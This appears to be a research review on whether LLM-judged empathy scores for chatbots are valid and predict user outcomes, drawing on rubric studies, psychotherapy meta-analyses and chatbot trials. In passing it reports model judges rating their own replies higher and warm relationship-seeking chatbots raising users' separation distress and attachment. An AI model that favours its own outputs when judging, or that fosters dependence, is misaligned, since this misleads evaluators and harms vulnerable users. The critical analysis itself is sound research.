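More capable models may write better replies to distressed users because they write better replies to everyone. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, using 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months. GPT-5.5 played a person in need of support, and each tested model replied three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. The last column of the table shows how the scores changed between two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on 26 shared scenarios.

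| Dimension | What earns a high score | Change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice restraint | Holding back advice the user hasn't asked for | −2.44 |
| Consistency | Not contradicting itself or the user's statements | −0.77 |
| Stable persona | Keeping the same voice throughout | −0.27 |
| Accurate reflection | Correctly naming what the user feels | −0.21 |
| Emotional calibration | Matching the user's tone and intensity | −0.15 |
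| Safety | Responding well to signs of crisis | +0.06 |
| Emotional tracking | Noticing when the user's feelings shift | +0.15 |
| Specific validation | Referring to what the user said, without platitudes | +0.23 |
| Recall | Bringing up earlier details at the right moment | +0.56 |

The average of the nine changes is only −0.32. A developer who looked only at the total would have missed a large change in how often the newer model tried to solve problems when users wanted to be heard. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to reflect and validate unless the user asked for advice, its restraint score rose from 5.91 to 9.32. Two judges from other companies also found a clear gain, though less than half as large. GPT-5 could evidently hold back, so its low score reflected its default behavior rather than a lack of ability. The later GPT-5.4 recovered 1.71 points without special instructions.

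Huang and colleagues conclude that general ability doesn't carry over evenly to this kind of behaviour. GPT-5 shows that newer models aren't always more empathic, but the move to GPT-5 was the only one of 26 moves to a newer model in which restraint fell by more than one point. Six moves brought gains of more than two points. Among Qwen models, overall scores correlated strongly with newer generation (a rank correlation of 0.80) and less strongly with larger size (0.57).

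The nine dimensions also overlap heavily, with a single component accounting for 89.7% of the variance in scores across the 49 models. Newer models may have improved at everything together, or the judge may have rewarded generally better writing on every dimension. Kearns's warning about factors that mostly reflect model size applies here too. To separate these explanations, researchers could check whether empathy scores still differ between models with equal scores on general benchmarks.

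Even the most distinctive dimension doesn't measure empathy alone. In one scenario, a young man with suicidal thoughts said he didn't want a hotline slogan but didn't want to be alone. GPT-5.4 urged him to contact someone at once and scored 8 for safety but 5 for advice restraint. Some people would call that urgency the most caring part of the reply. The rubric also has no dimension for agreeing with a mistaken belief, so the replies about Dana could differ on the most important point without the scores reflecting it.

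### When language models agree with each other

To check that their rubric measured empathy, Huang and colleagues asked four language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Qwen and DeepSeek, to give each of 50 conversations one overall empathy score without seeing the rubric. The models' average scores had a rank correlation of 0.748 with the rubric's scores. The correlations for individual models ranged from 0.474 to 0.726, and the OpenAI model produced usable answers for only 27 conversations.

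Agreement between judges is convergent evidence, but shared preferences could also produce it. Suppose 20% of the variance in each judge's scores reflects real empathy, 55% reflects a taste for polished, warm prose that all the judges share, and 25% is each judge's own noise. Two judges would then correlate at 0.20 + 0.55 = 0.75, but each would correlate with real empathy at only √0.20, or about 0.45. If the shared 75% were all real empathy, the judges would still correlate with each other at 0.75, but each would correlate with real empathy at √0.75, or about 0.87. Agreement alone therefore isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

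There are signs that model judges share biases or favor themselves. HEART's model judges tended to overrate warm, generic replies. In Huang's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated itself 1.42 points higher than its predecessor on advice restraint, while GPT-5.4 put the improvement at 1.00 and GLM-5 at 0.38.

Huang and colleagues answer part of this objection. They found that older judges' agreement with Claude rose gradually with the judges' ability, from 0.37 to 0.62. If agreement only reflected a style shared by models released around the same time, older judges should have agreed with Claude much less than newer ones did. The researchers interpret the gradual rise as better judges detecting a real quality, but more capable judges could also be better at recognising the style that developers reward. Stronger evidence for the rubric comes from chatbots the researchers created with deliberate faults,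 such as a flat manner or a habit of pushing advice. The scores matched 13 of 16 predictions about these chatbots. It would be useful to add a chatbot instructed to agree with everything to that test.

The scores agree much less with people's ratings. On 74 real conversations between people seeking and giving support, Claude's scores correlated with those of three other model judges at 0.75 to 0.85. On the 65 conversations with valid survey answers, the rubric's scores correlated at only 0.17 with how empathic the person seeking help had found the supporter. Most of those people gave ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5, which limits how high the correlation could be, and the rubric covers more than empathy. Still, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between their scores and human ratings remains unresolved.

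The check would have been more informative if the four models had also rated how intelligent or well written each conversation was. If those ratings too had correlated with the rubric at about 0.75, the rubric would be measuring general quality. Much lower correlations would have given better reason to call it a measure of empathy.

### Empathy as a label and as a technique

Rating scales from counselling research can also help separate empathy from a general good impression, because they cover particular techniques as well. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) compared model judges' scores on such scales with experts' ratings of counselling quality. Scores on an empathy item quoted directly from a rating scale did not relate stably to the experts' ratings across the three settings. Items about techniques, which described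 the behaviour expected at each level, transferred better.

One possible explanation is that the judges apply a definition of "empathy" that differs from what experts value in a particular setting. Noise in their scores is an unlikely explanation, because all but one gave the same score 80% to 98% of the time when they rated a session again.

The same approach could improve the scoring of the replies about Dana. Raters could judge whether a reply names the user's hurt instead of how empathic it is. On a second item, they could give a reply 0 points if it states the betrayal as fact, 1 if it doesn't address the accusation and 2 if it gently makes clear that the user doesn't yet know who told her boss.

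## Whether empathy scores predict what happens to people

If chatbots' empathy scores measure something that matters to people in distress, those people should fare better after talking to high-scoring chatbots than to low-scoring ones. Such a difference would be evidence of criterion validity. For decades, psychotherapy researchers have looked for a similar link between therapists' empathy and clients' recovery, and their results give a standard for judging the evidence on chatbots.

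### Empathic therapists and their clients

Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, combined 82 samples totalling 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between therapist empathy and client outcome (95% CI 0.23 to 0.33). This is close to the 0.31 that Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) found in 59 samples. A correlation of 0.28 means that empathy explained about 8% of the variance in outcomes. If both measures follow a bell curve, a client whose therapist is in the top half for empathy has a 59% chance of an outcome in the top half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The relation held across different kinds of therapy and problems, but its size varied considerably between studies.

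Ratings of empathy by clients, observers and therapists predicted outcomes better than measures of empathic accuracy did. Perhaps clients benefit from feeling understood even when the therapist has some details wrong. Or clients who rate both the therapist and the result may give similar answers to both. In *Patients' perspective on the therapeutic relationship and session quality*, for example, patients' ratings of their alliance with the therapist (their bond and their agreement on goals and tasks) correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the session. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients' and clinicians' ratings of the clinician's empathy correlated at only 0.12, and only the patients' ratings were related to the change in their anxiety.

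Observers' ratings also predicted outcomes better than accuracy measures did, which a shared rater can't explain. Accuracy may still matter. *Therapists' empathic accuracy toward their clients' emotions* (2019) found that clients reported more symptoms at the next session when therapists had misjudged their positive emotions.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. A recovering client may credit the therapist with understanding, and a therapist may find it easier to understand a client who is opening up and improving. *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes* examined therapy by text message and found that the positivity of therapists' language predicted clients' later symptoms in most periods, while symptoms did not predict therapists' later language. This is some evidence against reverse causation, but positive language isn't the same as empathy, and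 a third factor could affect both language and symptoms.

### Counting empathic reflections

In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (2023), Elliott, Bohart and colleagues studied whether therapists' use of empathic reflections was related to effectiveness. An empathic reflection is a response meant to show the client that the therapist understands, often by restating what the client said or felt. Across 43 samples with 2,710 clients and 214 results, the presence or frequency of reflections had virtually no relation to effectiveness. The largest overall estimate was a correlation of 0.02.

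| What researchers compared with reflections | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The client's next response | −0.01 |
| Ratings after the session | 0.01 |
| Outcome after therapy | 0.03 |

Complex reflections, which add a guess about unspoken meaning, did no better than simple ones. Reflections of a client's wish to change (0.12) and summaries of several things the client had said (0.15) looked slightly more promising, but neither result was statistically significant.

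These averages may be a little too close to zero. When a study reported only that a result was not significant, Elliott and colleagues entered a correlation of 0, which also makes the studies look more consistent than they were. But an older count of 14 studies shows no sign of a hidden benefit: eight found no association with outcome, five found a negative one and one found a positive one. Therapists might also use more reflections with clients who are struggling, which could mask a benefit. This explains the result on the client's next response less convincingly, because researchers there looked at what happened immediately after each reflection.

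Empathy can predict recovery even if reflections don't, because the correlation of 0.28 concerns how empathic the therapist is, while the correlation of 0.02 concerns how often the therapist uses reflections, whether well or badly. In two transcripts from one client's therapy, a coder would count one reflection each, though the client accepts only one of them. Late in her treatment, the client, called Paula, says she has become more assertive but worries about going too far. The therapist describes this as a healthy balance between taking control and being too aggressive, and Paula agrees. In an earlier session, the therapist guesses wrongly at the self-criticism behind Paula's feelings of failure. Paula says nothing, sighs, waits another 8.8 seconds and then says no.

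Elliott and colleagues conclude that a reflection's timing, delivery and adjustment to the client's reaction are critical. This is plausible, but they found no quantitative research on skilful and unskilful reflections. In the transcript studies they reviewed, researchers judged a reflection by whether the client accepted it and the therapy moved forward, not by whether the client later recovered.

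The result matters for scores of expressed empathy because schemes such as EPITOME give credit for similar techniques. Most AI replies also follow a template that includes paraphrasing or validation, whether or not the user needs either at that moment. A coder who sees only the reply can't tell whether it resembles Paula's good session or her bad one. A text chatbot has a related problem, since it can't hear a sigh, and a nine-second silence may only mean the user is typing.

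### Three claims about chatbots

Evidence that a chatbot helps people is often mistaken for evidence that its empathy score is valid. Testing each claim below requires a different comparison.

| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Chatbots help | People who use a chatbot and people who don't |
| Empathic chatbots help more | People who use more and less empathic versions of a chatbot |
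| Higher empathy scores predict more help | Outcomes for people who use chatbots with different scores |

Evidence about outcomes validates an empathy score only if it shows that higher scores predict better outcomes. A chatbot could relieve depression by teaching people to plan their day, whatever its empathy score. An empathic version could also help more than a cold one, even if a third version that merely wrote longer replies got the highest score.

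### Do chatbots help?

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers trained on dialogues written for mental health treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) reports on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts, and 104 to a waiting list (National Elf Service, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*). Therabot reduced all three kinds of symptoms more than waiting did (Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025).

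Participants also reported that they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as much as with a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review, reports that their average alliance rating was about 3.6 out of 5 and that few other trials had measured alliance. But a good average doesn't show that participants with higher ratings improved more. The trial also compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it can't separate the effect of empathy from the effects of the therapy techniques, the daily prompts or the expectation of getting better.

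A 2026 meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations in ten studies with 1,301 participants. But in eight studies with 1,161 participants, the effect on anxiety was 0.03 standard deviations and not significant.

Loneliness may be harder to change. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects on their relationships. Word games are a better comparison than a waiting list because they gave the control group a daily task too.

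### Do empathic chatbots help more?

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment to vary a chatbot's manner. The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B using a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity in adjustable amounts. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". In one trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

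Users rated relationship-seeking versions of the AI 10.3 points higher than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale of perceived understanding. This scale covered whether users felt connected, understood, and that the AI was aware of their thoughts and feelings, so it is close to a rating of perceived empathy. Yet users found both about equally helpful (a difference of 0.2 points), and four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health.

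This is the strongest evidence that a chatbot can make people feel more understood without making them better off. It is a limited test of empathy because the warmer versions also joked, talked about themselves and claimed to have lived experience. The participants were a cross-section of the public, and many may have had few symptoms to improve, so a trial with people seeking help for depression could turn out differently.

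#### An activity coach with three levels of empathy

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of empathy in a six-week study of physical activity, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*. They built three versions of a WhatsApp coach on GPT-4o. They told the non-empathetic version not to respond with empathy and let the standard version respond as the model normally would. The empathetic version had an extra component that looked for openings for empathy, such as "I could have done better", and chose a type of response based on how health professionals had answered similar messages.

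Participants talked with the coach every 48 hours, and its version changed each week. Each person was meant to use every version for two separate weeks, in one of three orders. After each conversation, they reported their recent daily steps and rated how useful the advice was, how strongly they intended to follow it, and how confident they were that they could. Once a week, they also rated the coach.

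Of the 33 people who began, 16 left before trying all three versions. The researchers excluded three more for inconsistent survey answers and one because of a set-up error, which left 13 for the main analysis.

| Measure | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Average change in steps within a week | −96 | +82 | +99 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
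| Confidence in following it (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness of the advice (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Users' weekly rating of the coach's empathy | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Steps increased by about 69 for each day in the study, whichever version people used. Several participants said the regular check-ins helped them stick to their plans, which might explain the increase.

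Users often couldn't tell the versions apart. Some rated the non-empathetic coach as the most empathetic, and many of the nine people who gave exit interviews hadn't noticed a difference. One said they "did not really care about it being empathetic". But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the non-empathetic coach significantly lower on all three EPITOME codes. Its scores for the standard and empathetic versions did not differ significantly.

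Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that empathy helped without users being aware of it. Intention and confidence rose faster with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one, by 0.011 points a day (p = 0.031 and p = 0.047). Fewer people also dropped out while using the empathetic version. Of the 18 who did not finish the six weeks, nine had their last conversation with the non-empathetic version, six with the standard one and three with the empathetic one.

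These findings are fragile. The percentages correspond to nine, six and three people, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if the versions were equally likely to lose users. The two significant trends came from an analysis of several outcomes and two comparisons between versions. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 34% even if there are no real effects. Any effect of one week's coach could also carry over into the next week.

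With 13 people, a simple comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 0.85 times the standard deviation of that difference across people. The study therefore can't rule out a useful effect of empathy, and it doesn't provide good evidence for one. It does show that when a difference in empathy seems obvious to researchers, they still need to check whether users notice it.

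#### Feeling able to cope with harassment

Bergner and colleagues also asked their readers, who imagined receiving an abusive comment, how well each reply would help them cope. GPT-4o's replies scored 5.45 out of 7 for coping confidence, compared with 3.83 for mental health professionals' replies and 3.96 for the public's. The difference between GPT-4o and the professionals was 1.15 standard deviations. Results were similar among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment.

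In a statistical model, replies from GPT-4o made people feel more heard, and people who felt more heard were more confident that they could cope. This link was stronger for severe abuse than for mild abuse. But the researchers varied who wrote the reply and did not vary how heard people felt. The same readers rated feeling heard and confidence in one sitting, so a general liking for a reply could have raised both ratings.

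Practical advice is another explanation. In the study's larger collection, the language models suggested an average of 5.6 coping strategies per reply, and the human writers suggested 1.3. One of the coping questions was whether the reply helped the reader make a plan of action and follow it, which a list of strategies would do without sympathy. Bergner and colleagues count support for taking action as part of empathic listening, so this isn't a flaw by their definition, but it means the result can't show whether understanding or sympathy increased confidence.

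Readers in the study only imagined being insulted, so they had no real abuse to cope with afterwards. Their confidence immediately after the imagined insult may not predict whether a real target of abuse reports it, sleeps better or stays off social media for a week.

### Do higher scores predict more help?

Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, come closest to testing this. They asked 125 adults with at least mild anxiety or depression to use a chatbot for an hour a week for two weeks. Participants completed symptom questionnaires before and after the two weeks, and rated the chatbot after their first conversation, so later improvement can't have caused the ratings.

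| First impression of the chatbot | Correlation with symptom change |
|---|---|
| Its responses were personalised | −0.29 |
| It was professional | −0.25 |
| It understood my concerns and needs | −0.22 |
| It made me feel heard or validated | Small, not significant |

The correlations are negative because symptoms fell more among people who gave higher ratings. The correlation for feeling understood (95% CI −0.39 to −0.04) is close in size to the 0.28 for human therapists and accounts for about 5% of the variance in symptom change.

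The evidence is weaker for empathy in particular. Ratings of the chatbot's professionalism predicted improvement at least as well as ratings of its understanding. Feeling heard or validated, which is closer to what many empathy scales ask about, did not reliably predict improvement. People who expected the chatbot to work may have rated it well on many qualities and then reported feeling better. The study had no control group, and the researchers worked for the company developing the chatbot.

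*Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) found weaker relationships for Clare, a chatbot that people can text or phone. The study followed people who had signed up online. After four weeks, the correlations between alliance ratings and depression, anxiety, loneliness and social anxiety were all between −0.20 and 0.20. But this analysis included only 53 of the 348 active users. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.45, so the result is compatible both with no relationship and with one as strong as that for human therapists. The remaining users were also unusual because they had stayed. After eight weeks, 94% of the active users had dropped out of the analysis.

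Li and colleagues compared scores from an LLM judge, Gemini, with users' reports. Gemini's score for emotional reactions correlated at 0.25 with how useful users found the coach's advice, at 0.16 with their intention to follow it and at 0.14 with their confidence. The reported significance levels were calculated as if the 237 conversations were independent, but the conversations came from at most 33 people, so the evidence is weaker than those levels imply.

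Of the three versions, the one that Gemini scored lowest for empathy on average had the highest average usefulness rating among the 13 people in the main analysis. When empathy scores and usefulness ratings do rise together, one possible explanation is that a user who reports a good week gives the coach something to praise. The praise could raise the empathy score while the user's success raises the usefulness rating, without either causing the other.

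A more basic problem is that each study used only one chatbot. Graupensperger's changed slightly between three groups, and Schäfer's was Clare. The correlations show whether users who felt more understood did better than other users of the same chatbot. They don't show whether a chatbot with an average score of 4.6 helps people more than one with an average of 4.2, which is what someone comparing chatbots wants to know. A trusting person may rate any chatbot highly and recover quickly with any of them. Scores would then predict which users recover, but choosing the higher-scoring chatbot wouldn't help them recover better.

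Sub-scores that overlap heavily would also make predictions hard to interpret. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* reports a trial of a relationship-support chatbot in which 16 items about the chatbot's therapeutic skills formed a single factor. Even if such a scale predicted outcomes well, researchers could not tell whether the prediction came from empathy or from a generally good impression.

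### Which outcomes count

Companies can easily measure how often users return, but frequent use doesn't show that a chatbot is helping. The survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that people who reported a stronger alliance used their chatbot more often, though not for longer at a time. But among Clare's users, those who sent more messages reported a weaker alliance (correlations between −0.28 and −0.36). Graupensperger and colleagues found no significant relationship between use and symptom change, although paying people for an hour a week probably reduced differences in use.

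People may also return because they have become attached. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress, meaning how sad users felt when their conversations ended. It was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions than with relationship-avoiding ones, and it rose in every group over the four weeks. Meanwhile, perceived understanding fell in every group, and fell faster with warmer versions. Users found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. A company that counted return visits as success could mistake this pattern for a benefit.

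An outcome that sounds positive can be ambiguous. In the trial with word games, chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two. That could mean the chatbot encouraged them to see friends, or that it left a need unmet. To tell which, the researchers would have to know whether participants then saw more people.

A useful set of outcomes would therefore include both benefits and harms. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised study, measured loneliness, time spent with people, emotional dependence and problematic use. For people seeking treatment, symptoms should be the main outcome. For an activity coach, steps recorded by a phone would be a better measure than the self-reported steps Li and colleagues used.

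When outcomes are measured also matters. A user whose chatbot endorses a false belief about a friend may feel better that evening but worse once the friendship is over. Measuring outcomes again several weeks after access to the chatbot ends would help reveal such harm and would also show whether any improvement depends on continued use.

### A trial that would test a score

Researchers could score a varied set of chatbots for empathy, randomly assign people to them and see whether people improve more with the higher-scoring ones. They would have to do the scoring before the trial, using other users' conversations, so that participants' recovery could not affect the scores. Random assignment would prevent trusting or optimistic people from ending up mainly with the high-scoring chatbots.

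The chatbots in the trial should come from several developers and differ in more than how warm their instructions are. If they were all the same model with different amounts of sympathy, a score that measured only sympathy would look valid. Even a simple change of instructions can alter more than sympathy. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a trial with Afghan women, the supportive version of GPT-4 was also told to use simple language and to avoid pushy questions and prompts about traumatic memories.

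How many people would such a trial need? For a simple correlation r, the number that gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is:

n = 3 + (2.80 ÷ z)², where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

For the human correlation of 0.28, z is 0.288 and n is 98. A much smaller correlation is more realistic here. The human figure may include reverse causation and differences between clients, which randomly assigning people to pre-scored chatbots would remove. Measurement error would weaken whatever relationship remained. If the correlation is 0.10, z is 0.1003 and n is 782. People using a chatbot that scored one standard deviation above average would then improve by 0.10 standard deviations more than people using an average one, or about 0.4 points on the 24-point depression questionnaire that Graupensperger and colleagues used.

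That number assumes that chatbots with the same empathy score are equally helpful. In practice, one may give better advice than another. Suppose such differences account for just 0.5% of the variance in outcomes. The required sample must then be larger by a factor of:

1 + (people per chatbot − 1) × 0.005

| Chatbots in the trial | People per chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 8,650 | About 34,600 |
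| 8 | 190 | 1,522 |
| 12 | 96 | 1,154 |
| 24 | 39 | 930 |

A study of three chatbots can't validate an empathy score, however many people take part. Adding people makes the average outcome for each chatbot more precise, but with only three averages, researchers can't tell whether empathy or some other difference between the chatbots produced the pattern. For the same reason, even a very large trial of one warm and one cold chatbot can't validate a score.

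A trial with 24 chatbots is therefore the most practical of these designs. For that number of chatbots, the formula gives a total about 11% too low because it ignores the uncertainty in estimating how much they differ. Correcting for this and allowing for 20% of participants to drop out raises the total to about 1,300 people, or 54 per chatbot. This total is smaller than the number Kirk and colleagues recruited for their four-week trial.

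The main outcome could be depression symptoms after eight weeks among adults with mild to moderate depression, with loneliness, dependence and time spent with people as further outcomes. A separate group that only completed the questionnaires would show whether the chatbots helped at all. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) included such a group alongside a therapy chatbot and ChatGPT. Safety checks would be essential because the study would deliberately assign some participants to low-scoring chatbots. In the study by Graupensperger and colleagues, when a conversation was flagged for possible harm, clinicians reviewed it within two hours.

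A result near zero would also be informative, because the 95% confidence interval, about −0.07 to 0.07, would rule out a relationship as strong as 0.10. Researchers could test several scores in the same trial without recruiting more participants. Before the trial, they could record each chatbot's average empathy ratings from recipients, outside readers and an LLM judge, along with its average reply length and a score for general ability. If reply length predicted recovery as well as the judge's empathy score did, there would be little reason to think the score measured empathy.
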